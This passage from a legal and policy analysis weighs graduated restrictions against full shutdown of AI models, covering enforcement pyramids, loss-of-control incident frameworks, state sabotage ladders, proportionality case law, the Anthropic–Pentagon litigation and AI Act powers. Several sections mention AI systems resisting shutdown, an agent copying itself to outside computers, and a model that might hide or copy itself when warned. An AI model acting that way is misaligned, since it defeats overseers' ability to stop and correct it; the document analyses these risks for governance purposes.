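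Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If a firm refuses to comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal prosecution, then a temporary suspension of the firm's licence and finally its permanent loss. The regulator moves back down when the firm reforms.

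They argued that an agency is weak if its only sanction is the most severe one. Braithwaite had already given the example, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), of a regulator whose one real power is to take a television station off the air. Politicians and the public would accept that only for an extraordinary offence, so a station that commits an ordinary one has little to fear. Criminal law has the same problem, since juries may refuse to convict when they think the mandatory sentence is too harsh.

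If the mildest available penalty is too harsh for a small offence, the offence goes unpunished, and if the harshest is too lenient for a grave one, a bold firm may profit from it. A pyramid of sanctions addresses both problems and also discourages delay. Firms can often save money by negotiating for months before they comply, but they save less if the penalties rise in the meantime.

Opponents of graduated restriction can cite this theory too, because it depends on having severe sanctions at the top. Braithwaite wrote that persuasion is less likely to work without them. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, he and his colleagues found a group that had enormous powers, such as closing a business or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them and relied on quiet pressure. They could not establish from the data whether these agencies achieved more than others, and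 Braithwaite presented the idea as tentative. However, he now cites later studies in *Responsive regulation* as evidence that the approach works.

Braithwaite (2014) also accepts, in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, that violence as the final sanction in the pyramid can be counterproductive. Switching off a model is not violence, but this qualification shows that a more severe final sanction does not always make the lower steps work better.

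### When a regulator should not start at the bottom

Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Smart regulation* (2017), generally support escalation but make two exceptions. The first is a serious risk of imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage, which makes starting gently too dangerous. The second is an encounter that will not be repeated, because tit for tat only works if the regulator can retaliate later. A regulator that can rarely visit a small employer may therefore be right to act firmly the first time, especially if the risk is high.

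Some AI cases meet one or both exceptions, as the table shows.

| Case | Imminent irreversible or catastrophic damage? | Only one chance to act? |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer's hosted model gives biased answers | Usually not | No |
| A hosted chatbot encourages self-harm | Yes, for the users affected | No |
| A hosted model gives usable help with a biological weapon | Yes, if a capable attacker has access | Possibly, since one answer may be enough |
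| A developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights | Yes, since nobody can recall every copy | Yes |
| An AI agent is copying itself to outside computers | Yes | Probably |
| A banned user returns under new names | Depends on what the user wants | In effect, yes |

In the chatbot case, the regulator's response depends heavily on how broadly the first exception is read. A single death is irreversible, so a broad reading would cover almost any product that can kill. A narrow reading, limited to mass harm, would let a regulator start with a warning while individual users died. Gunningham and Sinclair do not specify the scale of harm required, so anyone who writes the exception into a rule for AI would have to specify it.

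In the exceptional cases, there is no reason to start with mild restrictions, but full shutdown is not always necessary. A filter that reliably blocked every answer about biological weapons would be decisive even if the rest of the service kept running. However, it is hard to know whether the filter works while the danger is imminent.

Large developers deal with the same regulators for years, so the second exception seldom applies to the relationship as a whole. It can still apply to a single act, such as publishing dangerous weights, because a regulator may have many later chances to punish the developer but only one chance to stop the publication.

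Gunningham and Sinclair also warn that a regulator may have mild and severe measures but nothing in between. Governments are close to this position with downloaded models, because they can appeal to users or prosecute people who run a banned copy but cannot restrict the copy itself.

### Why regulators may not escalate

A regulator may have all the steps available and still fail to use them. Baldwin and Black, who drew partly on fifty interviews at the UK's environment department, say this can happen because an agency lacks money, information or political support, or because it fears a hostile reaction from business.

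A regulator may also refuse to take a mild step until it has the evidence for a severe one. In English fisheries, officials gave written warnings for some offences, but only if the evidence would probably have stood up in court. If lawyers demand the same proof for restricting an AI model as for shutting it down, partial measures lose much of their expected advantage in speed.

Escalation also depends on the firm understanding the message. Baldwin and Black found that several British agencies often shared responsibility for the same activity, so a firm might not know whose demands to take seriously. An AI developer may hear from a data protection authority, a consumer regulator and several foreign governments about the same model. A mild step by one of them is weak evidence of what the others will do.

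Firms may also care more about competitors than about regulators. A developer that fears losing customers to a rival may accept repeated small penalties as a cost of doing business. Baldwin and Black suggest that regulators should study what motivates a firm before choosing where on the pyramid to start, if the analysis doesn't take too many resources. Braithwaite has accepted part of this. In his later work, regulators still start with negotiation, but they use deterrence against "rational" firms and stop incompetent or irrational ones from operating.

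Moving back down the ladder can also be difficult. A harsh sanction may damage the trust on which persuasion depends, so a measure that is technically easy to reverse may still leave lasting resentment. The most severe sanction may never become credible, however many steps lead up to it. Baldwin and Black give the example of revoking a major utility's licence. If an AI model became as important as a utility, its developer could treat the last step it found credible as the harshest it would face, and decide whether it could accept that.

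### Automatic cut-offs and deliberate escalation

Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* applies escalation to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly. It divides these incidents by cause into accidental and adversarial. Accidental loss of control arises from how systems interact, for instance when many AI agents compete for resources faster than people can intervene. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against human control.

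For accidents, the framework recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can reset quickly. They suit accidents because disconnecting the systems from each other should stop the trouble. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

For adversarial incidents, the framework recommends graduated escalation through its severity classes. Shutting down networks or computing clusters comes after isolating particular systems and before cutting power. More senior officials must authorise each successive level, and every measure stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher borrows this ladder from Kahn and Schelling but notes that it is less about signalling than about proportionality and authorisation, so most objections about how an opponent might interpret a small step don't apply to it.

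The objection about delay remains, and it is strongest where the framework calls for the slower method, because an adversary can use the time between steps. The framework describes a short period in which a capable AI system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. If officials spend that period seeking permission for the next level, they may lose their best opportunity to stop it. However, under the framework, officials can start at the level that fits the severity, and automatic measures with extreme thresholds may sometimes suit adversarial incidents too.

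A false alarm could cause an automatic shutdown that cuts off hospitals and water supplies, so Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for the most severe measures. A company could more easily justify an automatic cut-off for one hosted model, since a mistake would do much less harm.

The division also requires a correct diagnosis. In the hijacking scenario, staff blamed an outside hacker when the model was responsible. Some accidents also develop slowly. The framework classifies dependence on AI that builds up over years as accidental, and a device that reacts to sudden change would probably miss it.

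### A ladder of sabotage between states

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply deterrence to governments in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to sabotage a rival's project before the rival can gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prospect of sabotage should discourage both sides from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Its escalation ladder runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and then to wider hostilities.

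This ladder is meant to stop a rival from building a system, whereas graduated restrictions limit a system already in use. The ladder is still a useful test of the theory because both sides are governments that can bargain.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the threat is unlikely to deter. AI research speeds up gradually, so a state can advance little by little without clearly crossing a line, and rivals may be unable to see how far it has progressed. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, noting that Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. But it grants that an escalation ladder might help a state prove its determination, because each step adds evidence of it.

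According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, small attacks could show a rival where the limits lie and leave time to negotiate, but the rival could expand its computing capacity so slowly that no single moment seemed to justify an attack. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a superintelligent American system to leave it powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of the whole sequence. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how quickly the odds fall when deterrence needs several uncertain steps to succeed.

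Another weakness of the first steps as signals is that victims may struggle to tell who attacked them, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A state that mistakes covert sabotage for an equipment fault will not learn that it has crossed a line. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that norms adapt to strategic realities and that nuclear deterrence would once have sounded absurd too.

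### Bargaining with a developer, restricting a model

In all these theories except Gruetzemacher's, a limited measure works mainly by changing someone's mind. A government reconsiders an invasion, or a firm decides that compliance is cheaper. An AI model does not become safer because its developer has halved the number of prompts that users may submit. The restriction helps only by preventing some of the harm, which criminologists call incapacitation. Braithwaite would use incapacitation on firms that do not respond to persuasion or penalties, and an ordinary model does not respond to them either. The enforcement pyramid therefore gives no reason to try a mild restriction on a dangerous model first. A reason would have to come from the losses a shutdown would cause and from uncertainty about the danger, as in the decision model.

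The developer does bargain, so a regulator has two decisions to make. How far it restricts the model should depend on the danger, and how severely it treats the developer can depend on the developer's cooperation. If a developer promptly reports a catastrophic fault and cooperates fully, the regulator could withdraw the model at once and impose no penalty. If a developer refuses for months to fix a minor fault, the regulator could fine it repeatedly while the model stays in service. A single ladder for both decisions would handle both cases badly.

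When a company voluntarily restricts its own model, there may be nobody to deter. But credibility matters if the company is warning users or business customers, who can change their behaviour to avoid a ban.

A model that anticipated its operators' actions would complicate this division. Gruetzemacher cites research in which AI systems resisted shutdown, and suggests that strong defences might deter a system weighing whether to seize control. If so, such a system would be more like Schelling's opponents. But nobody knows whether it would back down if warned, and a mild first restriction might alert it in time to hide or copy itself.

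Treating the two decisions separately also partly answers a legal objection to the pyramid. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, as reported by Baldwin and Black, objects that the pyramid ties the response to a firm's cooperation when it should reflect the seriousness of the offence. A cooperative firm can cause widespread harm and escape lightly, while an uncooperative one can be punished heavily for a minor offence. Basing restrictions on the danger posed by the model avoids this problem, but a graduated ladder can still be disproportionate in law if its penalties rise with the developer's defiance.

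## How courts apply the least-restrictive-means test

Courts ask whether a milder measure would have worked as well as the one the authority imposed. They do not usually require the authority to have tried the milder measure first, so it can answer with evidence and reasoning. Courts differ over who has the burden of proof, how closely judges check the answer, and who loses when nobody knows it.

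These tests bind governments, so a company that withdraws its own model has to consider its contracts but doesn't have to show that the withdrawal is proportionate. Few of the rulings concern AI. The leading ones deal with cattle hormones, antibiotics in animal feed, websites and a video app, and the 2026 cases about Anthropic concern a government department's choice of supplier.

### The European proportionality test

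EU judges applying the proportionality requirement consider first suitability, then necessity, then the balance between the measure's disadvantages and its aim. The standard statement of the requirement comes from the European Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), usually called Fedesa, which adds that an authority with a choice between several appropriate measures must take the least onerous. Feshti and Golemi point out that the question of necessity arises only between equally suitable measures. A milder restriction that only partly achieves the aim is therefore excluded as an alternative at the second step. Judges can still consider it at the third, when they weigh the severe measure's added benefit against its disadvantages.

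In Fedesa, makers and distributors of veterinary medicines challenged an EU ban on fattening farm animals with five hormones. They argued that the EU could have informed consumers instead, and that natural hormones were safe. The judges doubted that allowing only the natural hormones would prevent a black market in cheaper, dangerous substances. They also accepted the EU governments' uncontradicted evidence that allowing some hormones would require costly checks that might not work. Nobody had tried labelling the meat before the ban, and the court did not require the EU to test it.

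Because EU legislators have wide discretion over farm policy, the court would overturn the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". EU judges give officials similar latitude in assessing complicated science, but they may review a measure more closely if it interferes with a fundamental right such as free expression.

Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002) concerned an EU ban on feeding animals virginiamycin, an antibiotic that made them grow faster. The EU imposed the ban because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people, a danger that scientists could not yet confirm. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk, and Pfizer, the world's only producer of the drug, said the EU should have waited for better evidence.

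The EU's lower court upheld the ban. It held that officials could act before the danger was fully apparent, but not on the basis of a purely hypothetical risk. They had to assess the available science and give good scientific reasons for departing from their committee's advice. The judges also noted that farmers could manage without the drug at some extra cost and that the EU had to re-examine the ban later.

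A European authority could rely on the *Pfizer* judgment to shut down an AI model while the danger was still far from certain. But it would need a proper assessment of the evidence, which takes time, and its case would be harder to make if hospitals could not manage without the model.

### Blocking a whole platform to reach one page

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, considered an overbroad measure in Yildirim v. Turkey (2012). A Turkish court had ordered one website blocked because it considered the site insulting to the memory of Atatürk, the republic's founder. Google Sites hosted the website along with a great many others. The telecommunications authority told the court that it could block the website only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court agreed. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his own site, which had nothing to do with the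 case.

In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Turkey had violated Yıldırım's freedom of expression by blocking all of Google Sites, which hosted his website, over another user's page. Turkish law did not authorise blocking a whole hosting service, and nobody had shown that Google had been told about the page or had refused to remove it. The Turkish court had accepted the telecommunications authority's account of what was technically possible without asking whether a narrower block would work.

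The court found a violation mainly because the block lacked a clear legal basis, so the case does not establish that a government may never block a platform to reach one page. But it shows that technical difficulty is a weak excuse if nobody has checked it. AI companies can have the same difficulty, as Anthropic did with the June 2026 order that Rozenshtein described. If a government knew in advance that a company could not sort its users by nationality, it could not easily defend an order about foreigners as narrow.

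### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

American courts, which have no general proportionality test, examine milder alternatives mainly when a law burdens a constitutional right. How closely they examine them depends on the kind of law.

Strict scrutiny usually applies when the government restricts speech because of its content. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and is using the least restrictive means of serving it. Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to content. The government needs an important interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it does not have to use the least restrictive means. Ordinary business regulation needs only a rational basis.

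Ashcroft v. ACLU (2004) is the main authority on how good an alternative has to be. Congress had made it a crime for commercial websites to post material harmful to children, with a defence for sites that checked visitors' ages. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court kept the law on hold because the government had not shown that filtering software on families' own computers would be less effective. Filters were imperfect, but they could block foreign websites, which by one estimate carried 40 per cent of the material and which the law could do little about.

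The court compared the filter with what the law would actually achieve, not with perfect protection. The same comparison could weaken a government's case for shutting down an AI model. If attackers can get equivalent help from a rival's model the same day, shutdown prevents less harm than it seems to, and a decent filter may be nearly as effective.

Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that filters already existed when Congress passed the law, and that Congress acted because children were seeing the material anyway. In his view, the majority was wrong to count the status quo as a less restrictive alternative. A regulator could make the same objection about an AI company's existing safeguards, since their failure is often the reason for the order. The objection would be less persuasive against a new restriction that the company had not yet tried.

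Four years earlier, in United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, the court had considered a partial measure that was already in law. One part of a statute let any household ask its cable company to block sexually explicit channels, and another required cable companies to scramble those channels completely or show them only late at night. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of subscribers had asked for blocking, which the government took as proof that the voluntary system did not work. The court thought that few people might have known about blocking, or that few might have wanted it. It struck down the stricter rule because the government could not show which explanation was right.

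Uncertainty favoured the authority in Pfizer, but in Playboy and Ashcroft it favoured the people whose speech the government wanted to restrict. A company protected by strict scrutiny can therefore benefit from offering a new, untested filter, because the government has to prove that the filter would fail.

However, courts do not apply strict scrutiny to every restriction on content. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, reasoning that the law burdened adults' rights only incidentally, and upheld it.

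### The TikTok ban

In April 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States starting 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), TikTok argued that Congress could instead have required disclosures, limited the app's data sharing, or accepted a security agreement the company had offered. By TikTok's account, the agreement would have let the government suspend the app if the company broke certain terms, so TikTok was in effect offering graduated restrictions in place of a ban.

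All nine justices upheld the law. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim of keeping the personal data of 170 million American users from a foreign adversary did not depend on what the videos contained. That test gave Congress latitude to reject the milder options. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had upheld the law a month earlier while assuming that strict scrutiny applied, so the ban might have survived the stricter test too.

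Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had doubts about the choice of test, gave weight to the years that officials had spent exploring alternatives with TikTok before rejecting them. The law did not require those negotiations, but they gave the government a record it would otherwise have lacked. This supports the case for graduated restrictions, because attempting a milder measure can make a severe one easier to defend.

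The government then did not enforce the ban it had successfully defended in court. TikTok took itself offline in the United States on 18 January 2025 and returned the next day, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. On his first day in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He renewed the delay several times, although the statute allowed only one conditional extension of up to 90 days. Apple and Google, which faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, kept the app out of their stores until mid-February, by which time the attorney general had given them written assurances. In January 2026 ByteDance closed a deal that moved the US business into a joint venture, in which it kept just under 20 per cent.

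Supporters of partial measures can cite this as a severe measure that Congress enacted and the Supreme Court upheld, but a president would not impose on 170 million people. It resembles Braithwaite's television station, which no regulator dared take off the air. But the example also weakens their legal argument, because the obstacle was political and a better chance in court would not have removed it.

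The threat may still have had an effect. ByteDance gave up most of the business, though critics questioned how far the deal ended its influence over the app's recommendations. The danger, which concerned data and influence, was also slow to develop, so a president could delay for a year without visible harm. A president whose officials had just watched an AI model help attack a hospital would be under more pressure to act.

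### Does shutting down a model restrict speech?

American judges may look for milder alternatives only if they treat a shutdown as a restriction on speech, and that question is unsettled. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment's protection of speech applied.

The case for protecting AI output rests mostly on people's rights. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment covers much of what AI models produce, partly because users have a right to receive information and to use tools to create their own speech. Peter Salib replied in 2024 that a model's outputs are not protected speech, because no person chooses what the model will produce. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered the question in a lawsuit over the suicide of a boy who had used a chatbot. She was not prepared at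 that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it.

Whether First Amendment scrutiny applies also depends on the reason for the shutdown. In Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The closure stopped the sale of books, but it was aimed at conduct unrelated to the books, so First Amendment scrutiny did not apply. A government could make the same argument for shutting down an AI agent that had been breaking into computers. The argument would be harder to make for a model that had explained how to grow a pathogen, because the danger there comes from the information itself.

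If no speech is at stake, the American government may have no constitutional duty to consider a milder measure. A company would then have to rely on due process, the general rule against arbitrary agency action, or the requirements of the relevant statute. Whether speech is at stake matters less in European law, because proportionality also applies to limits on the freedom to run a business.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

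Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon centred on a statute of this kind. The company refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was having Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk", and he made the designation formal on 3 March.

The secretary relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. Section 4713 of title 41, enacted in 2018, gives agency heads a similar power and defines risk more broadly. Both require a written determination that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" to reduce the risk. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they were not reasonably available.

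Anthropic described section 3252 as requiring the least restrictive means necessary to protect the supply chain, but the wording is looser. The secretary does not have to try a milder measure first, and one might exist without being "reasonably available", for instance because it would take too long. But he has to decide whether one is reasonably available before he acts.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March. Her order faulted the department for ignoring the duty to consider less intrusive measures (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,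 2026).

Lin found that Hegseth had repeated the statutory phrase without making the reasoned determination that Congress required. The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum, dated the Monday after Hegseth's announcement, that did not discuss milder measures. Neither did six identical notices to congressional committees. An official later declared that the department had considered less restrictive means, but he gave no details. Lin refused to treat the failure as harmless because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

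Lin also found that the department could have taken the milder step of removing Claude through its ordinary purchasing powers. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The department replied in court that this would not deal with contractors who used Claude in their military work. Lin pointed out that this concern was not in the memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to cover it. Officials needed a good reason in March, and one they thought of during the lawsuit could not replace it.

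The duty to consider milder measures was only one of several grounds for Lin's ruling. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk, that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that it had denied Anthropic a fair hearing. She would probably have ruled the same way even if the memorandum had discussed alternatives.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on section 4713 on 25 September, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, whereas section 3252 refers to "an adversary". According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology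 trade association CCIA, the majority also thought national-security assessments called for more deference.

Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer argued the department could simply stop buying Claude. The majority was not persuaded, and said Hegseth could avert the risk by "making a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every contractor's use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

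On this reasoning, the time and effort needed to find out whether a milder measure would work are a reason to skip it. That would help an official facing a fast-moving AI incident, because carefully studying every partial restriction might take longer than the harm takes to occur. It also leaves the statutory condition with little effect, since a detailed inquiry nearly always takes longer than imposing a ban.

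The courts did not directly contradict each other. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision, thought that section 4713 also required deceptive or subversive conduct and did not apply to a contractor openly enforcing the terms of its contract.

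Neither court decided whether Claude's output is speech. Anthropic complained of retaliation for its own advocacy, which both courts treated as protected. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority in Washington found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The majority noted that the department had given the company a share of a $200 million contract in 2025, when its views were already well known.

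The two cases also show how much depends on interim orders. Lin's injunction came 23 days after the formal designation. In Washington, the court refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of managing military procurement during a war. The exclusion therefore stayed in force throughout the litigation. If an AI model could do most of its harm within a month, a government that avoided an interim order against it would get nearly all the benefit of a shutdown even if it lost the case a year later.

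Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the appeals court for the western states, according to Anthropic's brief in Washington (2026). For now, the section 3252 designation has no effect and the section 4713 exclusion stands.

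These rulings are an imperfect guide to how courts would treat a shutdown. The Pentagon was a customer choosing what to use, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can inspect. A regulator withdrawing a dangerous model would take it away from members of the public who wanted it, but would also have evidence of danger that the Pentagon lacked.

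### One order, with and without a partial measure

Suppose a regulator uses its statutory power to order a company to withdraw a hosted AI model from all users, after testers got the model to write working attacks on the computers that run water-treatment plants. In one version, testers defeat each filter the company tries within a day. In the other, the company has a filter that withstands two weeks of expert attack and affects less than 1 per cent of ordinary use.

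| Test | No filter works | A filter works about as well as shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| EU proportionality | The regulator should win if it has assessed the evidence properly | It should lose on necessity, unless judges defer to its doubts about the filter |
| US strict scrutiny | It has a good case | It should lose |
| US intermediate scrutiny | It should win | It has to explain why it stopped so much harmless use |
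| A statute worded like section 3252 | It should win if it recorded its reasons | It has to explain why the filter was not reasonably available |
| US rational basis | It should win | It should probably still win |

The model is equally dangerous in both versions before anyone restricts it. Only the filter changes the likely result, and it does so under most of the tests. Opponents of partial measures have a point here. The legal advantage that supporters claim for mild measures also makes severe ones harder to defend, because a judge who upholds the filter as reasonable has a reason to strike down the shutdown as excessive.

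The case is closer when the filter is less effective. In the decision model's first example, a restriction cost 5 and halved the harm. If the danger is 60 per cent likely, a shutdown considered alone prevents an expected harm of 60 at a cost of 40, which a judge could accept as proportionate. Compared with the restriction, however, shutdown prevents only 30 more in expected harm and costs 35 more, so the added cost outweighs the added benefit.

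The half-effective filter would not defeat the shutdown at the necessity step, because it does not work as well. The filter could still defeat the shutdown at the last step of the European test, where judges weigh a measure's burdens against its benefits. American strict scrutiny has no separate balancing step, so the regulator would be in a better position there if it could prove that the filter let half of the harm through. Judges do not calculate in this way, and many would hesitate to call a shutdown excessive when the harm at stake was mass poisoning.

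The regulator's earlier decisions would also become evidence. If it had accepted the filter in March and ordered a shutdown in June, the company would ask what had changed. The regulator could respond strongly by pointing to a new attack that got past the filter, which would be better evidence than any prediction it could have made in March. If it had only grown more worried, it would have little evidence to offer. A partial measure therefore helps the case for shutdown when it visibly fails, but hurts the case when it seems to work or when nobody is measuring its effects.

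A regulator can protect itself to some extent by limiting how long a shutdown lasts. It could withdraw the model from everyone for ten days while independent testers examined the filter, and promise a decision at the end. The shutdown would be decisive while it lasted but much less onerous than an indefinite ban, and the duty to re-examine it would count in its favour, as it did in Pfizer. The company could still object that ten days without service would permanently drive its customers to a rival.

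## What AI laws, bills and company policies provide

The regulator in the last example could by statute order a company to withdraw a hosted model, but few regulators have this power. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems. Each of the seven lets officials order a halt, requires a company to carry one out, or requires it to build in the means to do so. None of the forty fully explains how the parties should coordinate an interruption or who may decide that service can resume.

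The seven are the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean statutes, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling. Only three of them (the EU Act, the older Korean statute and the Vietnamese law) provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others can be narrow. Under the Californian law, for example, if a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but everyone else keeps access.

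Perez's survey left out measures against a single user, such as suspending the account of someone who misuses a service, which a Chinese rule lets providers do. These are among the mildest steps on an escalation ladder, so the survey is better evidence about powers to stop AI systems than about powers to restrict them. It also left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving. Texas officials, for example, can suspend or restrict an unsafe self-driving vehicle.

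### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

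The article does not require the Commission to take the three measures in order, although they look like steps of increasing severity. The Commission may, but need not, first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any promises the company offers binding. The middle measure has the most explicit trigger. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger at EU level. The article requires only that withdrawal be necessary and appropriate, though the general proportionality test also applies.

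A company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides. Officials can skip this step in an urgent case. The company can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but the measure stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it.

These measures are worded as requests in the article, but Perez treats them as binding because a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot itself switch the model off, however, so a company might decide that paying a fine would cost less than withdrawing the model.

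For high-risk systems, national authorities have the main public powers. When an authority finds under Article 79 that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system itself. The authority can therefore demand withdrawal immediately, but it must give the company time to act before imposing withdrawal, though it can shorten that time by setting an earlier deadline. Article 82 covers systems that follow the rules but still present a risk.

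Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a hospital or other organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk. This stops all use of the system at that hospital, but other hospitals can go on using it until someone else acts. The duty is demanding because the provider writes the instructions and the hospital usually cannot inspect the model.

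Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have a "stop" button or something similar, so that the person overseeing it can halt it safely. No public authority has the power to order that person to press it. Perez counts four parties with some power to halt a high-risk system: the overseer, the organisation using it, the provider and the national authority. The Act specifies whom each party must notify, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

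In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most duties on high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Articles 14 and 26(5) may therefore take effect later than the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### A required order for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, makes graduated restrictions compulsory. Under Article 51(3), a national regulator that wants to block a service temporarily must first exhaust its other powers to end the infringement, including orders and fines. The infringement must also be continuing and causing serious harm. The regulator then requires the company's management to produce a plan for ending it.

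If the plan fails, and the infringement involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, the regulator can ask a court to restrict access. It normally has to give interested parties at least two weeks to comment first. The court can order a restriction for four weeks and allow extensions. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission itself decides whether to impose a restriction, and judges review the decision later.

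The Turkish case about Google Sites helps explain the difference, since blocking a platform silences many users who have done nothing wrong. But a regulator following Article 51(3) could not block a service within days, however dangerous it was. It could use interim measures to prevent serious harm in the meantime, so a lot would depend on how good those measures were. Opponents of graduated restriction can fairly cite this article as a law that delays the severe step, though the delay comes from the requirement to exhaust other measures first, not from the existence of milder ones.

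### China, South Korea and Vietnam

China's 2023 rules on generative AI put suspension of a service last, but regulators don't always have to wait for a company to refuse to correct the problem. They can also suspend the service if "the circumstances are serious".

China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, have more steps. Since July 2026, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and must keep the relevant records. Regulators can suspend new user registrations and, if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, order the service to stop. Suspending registrations keeps more people from being exposed without cutting off existing users.

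China also has voluntary guidance on emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official guidelines that sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories. It also describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI with "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on further development or release. These lines mainly govern how a developer handles a model it is still building.

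South Korea's older statute has the most direct emergency power of the seven. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Officials do not have to take a milder step first. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies hold it and none is responsible for coordinating them.

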